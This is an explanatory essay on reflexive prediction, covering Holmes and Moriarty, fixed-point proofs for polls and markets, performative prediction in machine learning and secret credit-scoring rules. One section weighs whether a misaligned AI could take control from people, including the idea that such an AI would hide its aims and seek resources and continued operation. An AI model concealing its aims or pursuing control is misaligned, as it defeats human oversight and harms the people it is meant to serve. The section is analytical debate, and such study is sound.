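# Private forecasts and opponents who can model the forecaster

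## How a forecast can change what it predicts

Reflexivity is the feedback that occurs when people know or guess a prediction and their response changes the predicted event. Forecasting an eclipse does not affect it, but a rumour that a bank is about to fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, and those withdrawals alone may make the bank fail. Social scientists have argued since the 1920s over whether this feedback makes human affairs unpredictable in principle. Perdomo (2025) traces the argument through the economists Oskar Morgenstern and Herbert Simon and the sociologist Robert Merton in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. He also proves that a forecaster who can watch how people respond to published forecasts can efficiently learn to publish ones that match the outcomes on average.

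A forecast can also change what it predicts when it is kept secret, because other people may know the forecaster well enough to work out the forecast or what the forecaster means to do about it. In 1954 Simon and, separately, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that some published forecasts remain correct after people react to them, but they treated unpublished forecasts as free of the problem. How much protection secrecy gives matters in practice in central banking and military intelligence, and lately in arguments about advanced AI.

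### Public, private and inferred predictions

A *public prediction* is one that the forecaster announces to the people whose behaviour it concerns, as when a traffic app shows drivers that a road is clear. A *private prediction* is one that the forecaster keeps from those people, as when the manager of a clothes shop expects in October to have forty winter coats left over in January and tells nobody outside the shop. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) credit the distinction to Grunberg and Modigliani in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of research on forecasts that change what they predict. In Grunberg and Modigliani's account, public predictions could change the course of events, but private predictions had no causal power.

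A prediction is *self-fulfilling* if it comes true because people know of it, as with the rumour about the bank, and *self-defeating* if it fails because people know of it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example of a self-defeating prediction is a forecast of light traffic on a route, which draws drivers there until traffic is no longer light.

The coat example shows how people can work out a prediction that nobody has released. The shop has held a clearance sale every January for years. Regular customers never hear the manager's forecast of forty unsold coats, but they can tell that she expects a surplus and will cut prices. They put off buying, and in January sixty coats remain. The customers have acted on an *inferred prediction*, a private prediction that others work out from what they know of the forecaster. Strictly speaking, Grunberg and Modigliani's rule still holds, because the customers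 responded to their own guess and not to the figure in the manager's notebook. Her forecast is nevertheless twenty coats too low.

To make their guess, the customers had to know something about the manager's *type*, meaning the aims and abilities that determine what an agent will do. They needed to know only that she wanted an empty rail by February and had the authority to cut prices.

### Holmes and Moriarty on the train to Dover

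In 1928, Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with the mathematician John von Neumann, illustrated the difficulty with a story about two men who publish no forecasts. It appears in his University of Vienna thesis, *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"), although the thesis mainly criticized public prediction. He held that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would itself cause economic activity and so upset the outcome it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that he thought it impossible to forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone.

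It comes from Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Final Problem*. Sherlock Holmes is fleeing London by train with his friend Watson. From Dover he can cross to the Continent, and the train also stops on the way, at Canterbury. As it pulls out of Victoria Station Holmes sees his enemy, Professor Moriarty, on the platform, and assumes that Moriarty knows where he is going. Moriarty can hire a special train fast enough to catch up. If the two men get out at the same station, Holmes dies. The reasoning then runs as follows:

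1. Holmes expects Moriarty to race to Dover, so he plans to get out at Canterbury.
2. Moriarty, if he rates Holmes highly enough, foresees this and plans to stop at Canterbury.
3. Holmes, if he rates Moriarty highly enough, foresees that and plans to stay on to Dover.
4. Moriarty foresees that too and plans to go to Dover, which is where the reasoning began.

In Conan Doyle's story, the chain of prediction stops after the first step. Holmes and Watson get out at Canterbury and, as Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot* (2018) retells it, watch Moriarty's train pass towards Dover. Holmes remarks that there are limits to Moriarty's intelligence. Morgenstern asked what would happen if there were none. *Wrestling with Complexity* (Leonard, 2010) opens a chapter on Morgenstern's early work with his answer: either so much thinking would lead to no action at all, or the less intelligent man might as well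 have given himself up at Victoria, since flight was pointless. Morgenstern thought such cases were everywhere, and gave chess and strategy as examples.

Neither Holmes nor Moriarty has revealed his plans, but each knows what the other wants and how well he reasons, so each man's forecast includes the other's. Keeping quiet therefore does not by itself remove the regress. Whichever stations they pick, one of them would have done better at the other station had he known the other man's choice, so no pair of choices gives both men a reason to stick with their own.

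Being clever is not enough to save Holmes either. He has to judge how many steps ahead Moriarty will reason and then go exactly one step further. If Holmes had expected Moriarty to reason one step further than he actually did, Holmes would have stayed on the train and met him at Dover.

Morgenstern told the story again in 1935, in an essay on perfect foresight and economic equilibrium, and concluded that only an arbitrary decision can end the chain, not further knowledge. This is because an equally good reasoner can reach any decision that Holmes reaches by good reasoning. In their 1944 book on game theory, von Neumann and Morgenstern had both men randomise their choices. Futility Closet reports that Moriarty goes to Dover with a probability of 60% and Holmes gets out at Canterbury with a probability of 60%. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* quotes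 the book's description of Holmes as "as good as 48% dead" when he leaves London.

### A hidden forecast and a hidden plan

Holmes had two things to hide, his forecast that Moriarty would race to Dover and his plan to get out at Canterbury. Moriarty did not need to know the forecast. If he had guessed the station, he could have been waiting there, even if he was wrong about why Holmes chose it. A coin toss between the two stations would have given him an even chance of guessing correctly.

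Opponents can usually predict a plan without knowing the exact forecast behind it, because many different forecasts lead to the same plan. Suppose a shop manager will hold a sale whether she expects thirty spare coats or sixty. Her customers can predict the sale even if they badly misjudge how many coats she expects to have left, and only the sale affects what they pay. An opponent needs to know less about the forecast when fewer plans would suit the planner.

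An opponent's guess has to be precise enough to act on, and it has to come in time. Moriarty needed to know whether Holmes would get off at Canterbury or Dover, so "somewhere in Kent" would have been true but useless to him. He also had to guess before his own train passed Canterbury.

A private forecast can also change what it predicts when the forecaster acts on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a video platform whose model predicts that a visitor will like a certain video. The platform displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click on it, even if the visitor never sees the forecast. Acting on a forecast can also make it less likely to come true. In a medical example from Perdomo, a forecast of heart disease influences treatment, and the treatment can make the disease less likely. Anyone who sees the forecaster's action also has a clue to what the forecaster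 expected.

### The dispute over a sudden AI takeover

The same question has come up in arguments about whether an advanced *misaligned AI*, an AI system with aims that its developers did not intend and would reject, could suddenly take control from people. To prevail over governments, companies and billions of individuals, such a system would presumably have to predict much of what they would do. Sceptics object that people react to predictions and so make them wrong. An obvious answer is that the AI can keep its predictions private, which is the case that Grunberg and Modigliani regarded as harmless. The reply, which Moriarty could have given, is that people can anticipate a capable agent whose type they know, even if it tells them nothing.

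Sceptics of AI takeover mostly make related arguments rather than this one. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, an essay from the period of the language model GPT-3, Barak and Edelman argue that chaos makes events unpredictable even to a superior intellect over long horizons and among many agents who are themselves hard to predict, so extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-term strategy. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI, and doubt that the all-AI firm would have a decisive advantage.

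*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) explains how chaos limits prediction. In a chaotic system, a small uncertainty grows exponentially, so most of the information in the initial measurements soon becomes useless for prediction. Weather simulations are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than historical averages. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too, and they suggest that this might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate.

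Other sceptics doubt that an AI could get so far ahead at prediction. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) argues that the takeover scenario depends on an agent rapidly improving its predictions by modifying itself, and uses a Bayesian model of a reasoning agent to argue that such improvement has important limits. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that forecasts of elections and similar events have a large unavoidable error, and that human forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events. They also expect individuals and institutions to adapt to AI over decades, but that adaptation would happen whether or not anyone had guessed the AI's forecasts.

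Whether or not these arguments are right, they do not depend on reflexivity. A weather forecast, for example, does not affect the storm it predicts. Chaos and irreducible error would hamper an AI even if nobody ever guessed what it expected, so keeping its forecasts secret would not reduce these problems, and an opponent's ability to guess its plans would not make them worse.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the reflexive objection. It criticises AI that developers build as if the world did not respond to it. In an invented example, rival booking systems learn to make phantom reservations, restaurants respond by overbooking, and restaurants that are full on paper end the evening with empty tables. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the harder such a system exploits patterns in past behaviour, the faster people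 and other systems adapt, until the patterns disappear. They expect the effect to be stronger for more capable systems.

Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that even a very capable AI could predict the adaptations too. Past data cannot contain the world's response to a system that has never existed before, and there are too many possible combinations of behaviour to model. The third reason is reflexivity itself. People who expect a system to predict them may adapt to the prediction, so the forecast becomes one more thing they take into account when they decide. This can happen even if the system never publishes its forecasts, because people only have to expect that someone or something is forecasting what they will do, as Moriarty and Holmes both do.

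This argument supports the sceptics but does not establish their conclusion, because an AI that misjudges how people respond to it could do a great deal of damage and conceivably still end up in control. Trivedi and colleagues are writing about whether such an AI would cooperate. They grant that the older worry about a misaligned optimiser has merit, but they focus on a different kind of failure.

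The argument from chaos also has a gap, because a plan may succeed without a detailed forecast. One reader who replied to Heninger and Johnson pointed out that people cope with the weather by preparing for whatever it does, and that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where control is possible. Another thought that an intelligent planner would simply choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable things. This seems right, and it weakens any inference that an AI cannot beat us because it cannot forecast us in detail. A third reader answered that opponents who can keep correcting course, and who base some decisions on randomness the AI cannot influence, may undo its interventions even if they are much less intelligent than it is. Using randomness as a defence in this way is close to Morgenstern's arbitrary decision.

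*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, compares predicting such an AI to playing against Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than its human opponents. A human player cannot predict the program's moves, since that would take equal skill, but can easily predict that it will win. By the same reasoning, the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict its particular actions and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals.

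This supports the idea that people can anticipate a capable agent, though it comes from writers who fear takeover. It helps the sceptics less than it seems to, because someone can know that Stockfish will win without knowing any good move against it. For an inferred prediction to upset an AI's plan, people would have to guess the plan itself, in enough detail and early enough to block it, or be able to refuse to play, as a chess player who expects to lose can. Whether people could refuse depends on recognising the AI's aims beforehand, and a misaligned AI would have reason to conceal them. The thesis of instrumental convergence holds that agents with very different final aims would seek many of the same means, such as resources and continued operation. If so, people could partly get round the concealment by guessing some of what the AI will do without knowing what it ultimately wants.

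## An election poll and a price forecast

A pollster expects a candidate to win 52% of the vote. If she publishes that figure, some of the candidate's supporters may stay at home because the race looks won, and a few waverers may move to the underdog. She can lower her figure to allow for this, but voters will then react to the lower figure, and she has to adjust again. Morgenstern was pessimistic about public forecasts because of regresses like this one, and the two proofs of 1954 answered his concern. Simon's proof dealt with election polls. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, treated the problem more generally and worked it out for a commodity market, where suppliers decide how much to produce partly based on a price forecast.

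### A forecast that allows for its own effect

A forecaster announces a prediction *P*, and the outcome is *p*. People react to the announcement, so the outcome depends on it. The function *R* gives the outcome that would follow each possible announcement, so *p* = *R*(*P*). A public prediction is correct if *R*(*P*) = *P*. Such a *P* is a *fixed point* of *R*, a prediction that still comes true after people have reacted to it.

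A fixed point must exist if *R* is continuous and the variables are bounded. Continuity means that a slightly different announcement never makes the outcome jump. A vote share is bounded because it always lies between 0% and 100%. The existence of a fixed point then follows from L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem that a continuous function mapping a solid shape, such as a disc or a ball, into itself leaves at least one point where it was.

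For a single number, a drawing is enough. The announced share runs along the bottom of a square, from 0% to 100%, and the resulting share runs up the side on the same scale. The two are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. *R* is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal because the outcome cannot be lower than 0%, and it ends on or below the diagonal because the outcome cannot be higher than 100%. If the curve can be drawn without lifting the pen, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the announcement is correct wherever they meet.

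Brouwer's theorem gives the same conclusion when the forecaster announces several figures at once, such as the vote shares of five parties, and each outcome may depend on all the announced figures.

The proof shows that a correct announcement exists, but the forecaster has to know *R* to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this requires knowing every equation in the model, including how far people will believe the announcement, because each degree of belief gives a different *R* and a different fixed point. A correct public prediction may therefore exist without any forecaster ever finding it.

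### Why the private prediction looked easy

If nobody hears the forecast, it doesn't affect the outcome, and *P* drops out of the equation. The forecaster has to predict the outcome from ordinary knowledge of voters or markets. This can be very hard, because data are poor and theories are wrong, but none of the difficulty comes from people's reaction to the forecast.

Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 result builds on this case. They argued that if a correct private prediction is possible, a correct public one is possible too. Either people ignore the announcement, and the private figure is also the right public one, or they react to it, and the forecaster can in principle learn how they react and allow for it. They added that the argument did not establish whether correct private prediction is possible. They therefore concluded that the major difficulties of social forecasting "turn out to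 be those of private prediction". Rochberg (1967) quotes their conclusion at length in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, a paper for the RAND Corporation.

Grunberg and Modigliani accepted that private prediction is hard, because the ordinary difficulties of social science remain once a forecaster has dealt with reflexivity. But they took for granted that an unannounced forecast causes no reaction, and the case of Holmes and Moriarty casts doubt on that assumption.

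### A poll that nobody publishes

An invented example shows how much depends on that assumption. A candidate will get 52% of the vote if nobody announces a forecast. If a pollster announces *P*, the result is

*R*(*P*) = 0.52 − 0.2(*P* − 0.5).

The candidate loses a fifth of a percentage point for every point the poll puts her above 50%. Announcing a poll result of exactly 50% has no effect, as if voters who hear no poll assume a close race.

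If the pollster announces her private figure of 52%, the candidate gets 0.52 − 0.2 × 0.02, or 51.6%, and the forecast is wrong. The fixed point satisfies *P* = 0.52 − 0.2(*P* − 0.5), which gives 1.2*P* = 0.62 and *P* ≈ 51.67%. If she announces that figure instead, the candidate gets that share of the vote.

Now suppose the pollster publishes nothing, but a share *s* of voters work out her forecast for themselves. They know the last election result and the state of the economy, and they notice that the candidate has stopped advertising in places she used to worry about. If these voters react as they would have reacted to a published poll, the result is

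*R*(*P*) = 0.52 − 0.2*s*(*P* − 0.5).

With *s* = 0, this is the case Grunberg and Modigliani had in mind, and the correct private forecast is 52%. With *s* = 0.5, the equation becomes 1.1*P* = 0.57, and the correct private forecast is about 51.82%. With *s* = 1, the private forecast must equal the public one, 51.67%. In general, the candidate's margin above 50% is 2/(1 + 0.2*s*) percentage points.

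The reply to Grunberg and Modigliani is that *s* may be greater than zero. If it is, a private forecaster faces the same kind of problem as a public one, and a pollster who sticks to 52% will be wrong. She can still forecast correctly, but she has to account for the voters' reaction. If she privately writes down 51.82%, she will be right even though half the electorate has guessed her figure, because the inferred prediction is also a fixed point.

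A pollster who keeps her forecast private also has to estimate how many voters are guessing and what they guess. If she published, she would know what figure they had seen. Suppose the half who guess all settle on 54%. The candidate then gets 0.52 − 0.1 × 0.04, or 51.6%, instead of the 51.82% the pollster wrote down. An error in the voters' guess therefore becomes an error in her forecast unless she has foreseen it.

 

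In this example, the voters' reaction changes the result by less than half a percentage point, and real effects may also be small. Rochberg reports that a review of research on American elections found no evidence that published polls had a large net effect on results, but some evidence of several small effects.

Rochberg also saw that forecasters can reveal predictions without stating them, and he counted any act that implied a forecast as a prediction. Even silence can reveal a forecast when people expect one. In his example, basketball coaches routinely tell their teams that they will win, and players discount what they hear. But if the coach of the weaker team makes no prediction, his players may conclude that he expects a heavy defeat, and their morale may collapse.

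### Suppliers who already know the forecast

Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, proposed that firms' expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. In his theory, on average, everybody infers the forecast.

His simplest case is a crop that farmers cannot store and must plant before they know the price. Prices and quantities here are deviations from their normal levels. Buyers take β units less for each unit the price rises, and farmers produce γ units more for each unit they expect it to rise. If farmers expect a price *P* above normal, they grow γ*P* units more than normal, and the price has to fall to (γ/β)*P* below normal for buyers to take the whole crop. With γ/β = 0.5, an expected price of 10 above normal leads to an actual price of 5 below it. The only expectation that is right on average is *P* = 0,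 the normal price. Weather still moves the actual price, but nobody can foresee that at planting time.

Muth thought farmers would arrive at this expectation because errors create opportunities for profit. If the theory predicted prices much better than the firms did, an insider could profit by speculating in inventories, running a firm or selling forecasts. These opportunities disappear only when the firms' average expectation matches the theory. Muth concluded that a public prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense will have no substantial effect unless it rests on inside information. Without such information, the announced price would be the one suppliers already expect.

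Muth did not assume that each firm solves the equations or forecasts perfectly. He cited studies in which the average expectation in an industry was more accurate than naive models and as accurate as elaborate systems of equations, although firms disagreed considerably and generally underestimated the size of changes. These studies are decent evidence that firms can collectively reach a forecast that nobody has given them. They are weaker evidence about a single opponent, whose errors are not averaged with other people's. The exception for inside information is also large, because a forecaster with secrets to keep usually has such information.

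### Objections to the proof

The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to describe a process in which the forecaster adjusts her figure for the public's reaction, then adjusts it again for the reaction to the adjusted figure, and so on. If the figures converge, she eventually reaches a forecast that remains correct after the public reacts to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this reading a tempting mistake. Their theorem does not require the sequence to converge.

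In the invented poll, if the pollster starts at 52% and each time announces the result that her previous figure would have produced, she gets 51.6%, then 51.68%, then 51.664%, approaching 51.67%. If voters react more strongly, with 1.5 in place of 0.2, the same procedure gives 49%, then 53.5%, then 46.75%, and the figures swing further apart at each step. A fixed point still exists at 50.8%, and a pollster who knows *R* can solve for it directly and announce it once. Her choice of number also matters more in this version, because the candidate would get 49% and lose if she announced 52%.

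Another objection concerns continuity, since voters come in whole numbers and make discrete choices. In a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, the cosmologist John Barrow argued that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He was replying to a review of his book *Impossibility*, in which the economist Steven Durlauf had written that this criticism missed the point. Simon had returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

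Barrow is right about the theorem as it stands, but this matters little for an election, because some announcement will still be accurate to within one vote, which is all a pollster needs. Suppose there are 10,000 voters, and raising the announced total by one vote never changes the actual total by more than one vote. The actual total is at or above the announced total when the announcement is zero, and at or below it when the announcement is 10,000. As the announcement rises from zero to 10,000, the difference between the two totals must therefore either reach zero or change sign. Each step changes the difference by at most two votes, so if it skips zero, the announcements on either side are each wrong by only one vote.

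Sudden jumps in behaviour are a more serious problem than whole numbers. If enough voters desert a candidate when the polls put her at 50% or above, and return when the polls put her below 50%, there may be no correct announcement. The extreme case is an opponent who always does the opposite of what the forecaster says. Grunberg and Modigliani thought their conditions were normally met in the social world, but Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, gives a reason to be less confident. He found that in a general model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

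### People who copy and people who do the opposite

Palacio-Vera objects that the 1954 argument leaves out how people learn from their mistakes. He models a large group in which each person chooses between two actions based on what they expect the others to do. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most people to do, like drivers avoiding the busy road, while "trackers" do the same, like depositors in a bank run. After each round, people correct their expectations by a fraction α of their last error.

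When the group contains a fair number of hermits and people correct only part of each error, behaviour settles at a level that depends on people's incentives, not on what anyone announced. A forecaster who predicts that level will eventually be right whether or not she publishes. She does not need to know how many people believe her, as a public forecaster did in the 1954 model. If everybody is a hermit and corrects the whole error each time (α = 1), behaviour swings back and forth indefinitely because everyone avoids the road that was busy yesterday, and a private prediction of the settled level fails.

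With trackers, public prediction is easier than private prediction, which reverses the old ranking. Any expectation that a group of trackers shares fulfils itself, so the group has no level of its own to settle at. A public prediction therefore comes true if everybody believes it, but a private one is generally impossible because expectations can shift abruptly for no reason the forecaster can see. A private prediction can still succeed if the forecaster knows exactly how far people will believe her. In Palacio-Vera's example, she announces that seven-eighths of the group will cooperate, knowing that the actual share will be half of whatever she says. Her private prediction of seven-sixteenths is then correct, although her public one is false.

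The claim that private predictions are immune to reflexivity fails for trackers even if nobody guesses the forecast. Depositors create the feedback by watching each other, with or without a forecaster, and a forecaster who stays silent only gives up her chance to influence it. Palacio-Vera's results depend on simplifying assumptions, including that people revise their expectations mechanically and that no event requires a minimum number of participants, though a real bank run probably does.

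He thinks correct private prediction is uncertain even with hermits in the group, because it requires the settled level to be stable and unique, and people to reach it before circumstances change it.

### Forecasts made by machine learning

In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought the problem into machine learning under the name *performative prediction*. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model the developer chooses. Their framework replaces this assumption with a *distribution map*, a function that gives the data that would result from putting each possible model into use. It corresponds to *R*, but it takes a whole model as input and returns a whole pattern of data.

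The framework separates two goals that the poll example combines. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have predicted better on the data that resulted from its use. A developer who retrains on those data has no reason to change the model, so it is a fixed point of retraining. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the smallest error when each candidate is tested on the data that would result from its own use. A stable model can have a much larger error than an optimal one.

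Perdomo proves an extreme form of this in his 2025 paper. Forecasts can match outcomes on average, even within every group a tester might pick out, and still explain none of the variation between individuals. In an invented example, pupils' results follow their school's forecasts, so a pupil with a forecast of 50% has an even chance of passing and a pupil with a forecast of 100% always passes. If the school gives everyone 50%, half of them will pass. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't distinguish the pupils who will pass from those who will fail. If the school had forecast 100% for everyone, every pupil would have passed, so those forecasts would also have been calibrated, and each one would have been correct.

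The same paper removes the continuity requirement. Perdomo lets the forecaster choose among announcements at random and requires forecasts to match outcomes only on average. Outcomes can then jump as the forecast changes, as long as they stay within bounds. When the forecaster learns from *n* observed responses, her error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. This is of limited use to Simon's pollster, who would need many similar elections and would have to publish forecasts to see how voters respond.

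Two reviews describe the field as of early 2026. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the subject as a loop in which a developer optimises a model and the data then shift in response to its use. It defines the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data they induce. It also covers adversarial attacks, in which someone changes an input as little as possible to change the model's output. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) offers practitioners a matrix for rating how strongly a model changes its surroundings and how serious the changes are, and calls for practical governance rules and more study of long-term effects.

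The distinction between public and private prediction matters less in this literature than it did in 1954. A distribution map records how the world responds once a model is in use, and people can respond because they have read the model's output, guessed it or felt its consequences. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, complained that writers used the term "reflexive prediction" for quite distinct phenomena, and a distribution map has the same drawback when it lumps these three reasons together. Finding out what secrecy is worth requires comparing a model that people can read with the same model when they have to guess.

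### Loan applicants who guess the rule

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) made that comparison for scoring rules, such as the one a bank uses to approve or reject loans. Applicants have an incentive to game such a rule, for instance by holding several credit cards, which has no bearing on whether they will repay. Earlier researchers designed rules that account for gaming but assumed that applicants know the rule. Many lenders keep theirs secret, and people try to work it out anyway. In Germany, volunteers donated their data to a project that aimed to reverse-engineer the secret formula of the credit agency SCHUFA.

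In the model, the bank chooses a rule *f*. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant and rejection −1, so she will accept a loss of up to 2 from changing her details to turn a rejection into an approval, and she picks the change that achieves this with the smallest loss. If *f* is secret, she sees *m* other people's details and results, forms an estimate *f̂*, and changes her details to satisfy *f̂*, but the bank still judges her by *f*. Ghalme and colleagues define the *price of opacity* as the bank's error rate when applicants respond to *f̂*, minus its error rate when they respond to *f*. If this difference is positive, the bank would make fewer errors by publishing *f*.

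The price need not vanish as the applicants' estimate improves, because people who game a rule move only just far enough to pass. Suppose that applicants with a score of 0 or more are creditworthy, and that anyone can raise her score by up to 2 points. A bank that expects gaming sets the pass mark at 2. If applicants know this, everyone between 0 and 2 moves up to exactly 2 and passes, nobody below 0 can reach 2, and the bank makes no mistakes. Now suppose applicants believe that the pass mark is 1.95. Those between 0 and 1.95 move to 1.95, those between 1.95 and 2 stay where they are, and the bank rejects them all. If scores follow a standard bell curve, this error of 0.05 leads the bank to reject creditworthy people who make up about 48% of all applicants.

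Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose result changes in this way the *enlargement set*. Every member would be approved under an open rule but is rejected under a secret one. These rejections can occasionally help the bank, since some of those people should not have had a loan, but only by correcting mistakes it would have made under an open rule. The price of opacity must therefore be positive when the enlargement set's share of applicants is more than twice the open rule's error rate.

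In a simulation of 5,000 applicants with bell-curve scores, secrecy raised the bank's error rate by about 50 percentage points when applicants saw only a handful of examples. The extra error fell as applicants saw more examples, but levelled off at about 30 points after around 100, even though their estimates of the rule were almost perfect by then.

A second test used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American website where people lend to each other. The researchers took six details that a borrower could change or influence, such as the amount requested and the use of available card credit, and treated Prosper's risk grades as the correct answers. Secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few examples, and by about 4 points even when they saw 4,096. With few examples, the lender rejected about half of the qualified borrowers it would have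 approved under an open rule.

Prosper once had a social network, so Ghalme and colleagues could also simulate what borrowers would learn from their contacts. One woman qualified for a loan on her true details, but all but one of her contacts had been turned down. This gave her a distorted idea of the rule, and the changes she made to satisfy it lost her the loan. In general, borrowers with few connections fared worse.

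These results come from simulations that use real borrowers' records and a rule the researchers designed. Actual applicants may be more cautious or less calculating than the simulated ones. The simulations also test only what happens when a rule designed for people who can read it is kept secret, so they don't show whether a bank could do better with a rule designed for secrecy from the start. Secrecy doesn't always hurt the rule's owner. When scores came from two overlapping bell curves, the price of opacity was negative no matter how many examples applicants saw.

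Still, the results show that a rough guess of a private forecast can hurt the forecaster more than an exact one. The bank in the example would have made no mistakes if applicants had known the pass mark exactly, but their guess was slightly off, and that ruined its results. Because the rule was secret, the bank also couldn't tell how applicants would respond to it. Ghalme and colleagues prove that a bank which knows what estimate applicants will form of any rule it might choose can again learn a rule close to the best available, without publishing anything. Similarly, the pollster who wrote down 51.82% could keep her forecast private and still be right, but only by forecasting what the voters would guess.

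## An opponent who recomputes the secret prediction

The voters in the invented poll react to the pollster's figure, but they do not care whether she is right. A poker player, by contrast, wants the others to be wrong about his hand, and a general wants the enemy to be wrong about where he will attack. The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that secrecy cannot protect a prediction from such people if they know what the predictor knows, because they can make the same prediction themselves and then do something else.

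In the debate that followed, the *predictor* tries to foresee a choice, and the *avoider* makes that choice and wants the prediction to fail. Most of the debate is about how much each would have to calculate.

### From announced predictions to secret ones

Scriven starts with predictions that people reveal without announcing them. An insurance agent reads a driver's record and refuses to cover him for collisions. The driver can tell that the agent expects another accident, so he may drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong. In a second example, an acquaintance smirks and tells a man he knows whether the man will marry his girlfriend. The man learns that a prediction exists but not what it is. If proving it wrong matters more to him than the marriage, he can toss a coin, which leaves the acquaintance an even chance of being right. A fair draw among *n* options leaves the predictor a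 1/*n* chance.

In the last example, the predictor gives no sign, and the avoider only suspects that someone has made a prediction. Scriven thinks the avoider's best course is to work out the prediction from what the predictor knows about him, and then act against it.

Scriven denies that secrecy helps a predictor whose reasoning the avoider can reproduce. He is answering the obvious objection that psychologists never supposed they could announce every prediction to the person concerned and still be right, and that they can keep their predictions to themselves. "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," he writes, arguing that the predictor has no true prediction to hide from such an avoider.

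His proof has three conditions:

1. The avoider chooses rationally between at least two options and is able to take any of them.
2. His wish to falsify the prediction outweighs everything else. If the best option is worth 10 to him and the worst is worth 7, surprising the predictor must be worth more than 3, so that he would rather take the worst option by surprise than the best one as expected.
3. He knows what information the predictor has, and he has the means to work out what follows from it before he must choose.

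Suppose that the avoider has to take the left or the right road. The contradiction then goes as follows:

1. Assume that the predictor's information correctly implies that he will go left.
2. The predictor is rational and accepts the information, so she predicts that he will go left.
3. The avoider has the same information and knows that she is rational, so he works out that she expects him to go left.
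4. He cares more about surprising her than about which road he takes, so he goes right.
5. Her information therefore implied something false, which contradicts the assumption.

Scriven concludes that the predictor's information either contains an error or implies no definite choice. She has told nobody anything at any step.

A critic might reply that if the predictor knew everything about the avoider, he would have to do what she foresaw. Scriven answers with an experiment on himself. Somebody guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. An omniscient psychologist would have had an even chance of making the same guess, so one trial proves little. After ten trials, the chance that none of the guesses matched the psychologist's prediction is only 1 in 1,024. Scriven can therefore almost certainly defy even an omniscient psychologist's prediction once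 he hears it. The experiment supports the claim about announced predictions reasonably well. It applies to secret predictions only through the third condition, because an avoider who can recompute a prediction is in the same position as one who hears it. The experiment does not test whether real avoiders can recompute predictions.

### What recomputing is worth

An avoider could draw lots, so Scriven also works out how much more the avoider gains by recomputing the prediction. Let *u* be the value of surprising the predictor. A fair draw among *n* options surprises her with probability 1 − 1/*n*, so it is worth *u*(1 − 1/*n*) on average. If the avoider knows her prediction and acts against it, he gets *u* for certain, which is *u*/*n* more than the draw. That difference is half the value of surprise with two options and a twentieth of it with twenty.

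This formula leaves out any difference in the options' own value. It also works only if the avoider has a prediction to recompute. If the predictor knows that he is set on defeating her, she will usually realise that her information implies nothing definite and will have to guess, so he will have no reasoning to copy. Scriven accepts this and concludes that in many cases, though not all, the avoider's behaviour will be about as unpredictable as a random draw.

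An avoider can also add options. In Scriven's Cold War example, Soviet planners are choosing whether to bomb New York or Los Angeles, and the United States has enough missile defences to give one of them a 75% chance of protection. If the Americans have to guess which city, their chance of protecting the target is 37.5%. If the planners add three more cities, it falls to 15%. The Soviet Union may destroy a smaller city than it wanted, but Scriven thinks the better odds would more than make up for that.

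### What defeats the avoider

Scriven's avoider has to know what the predictor knows, and Scriven admits that the avoider may be wrong about this. The predictor may have information he doesn't know she has, such as a psychologist's report on habits he has never noticed in himself. She can then work out both what he will think she predicted and how he will react to that. Scriven replies that whatever one observer can learn, another can too, so the avoider should hire his own observers.

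He adds that such errors tend to be discovered once the predictor acts on her prediction. The avoider sees that she has outguessed him and either improves his reconstruction or switches to drawing lots. Scriven therefore advises the predictor to save hidden information until she can gain a great deal from it at once, because each use helps to give it away.

Overrating the predictor is also dangerous. Suppose a man plans to stay at home on Friday and writes this in his diary. He then goes out because he believes his rival has read it. She has never seen the diary and knows only that he usually goes out on Fridays, so she predicts that he will go out. She is right because he overestimated what she knew.

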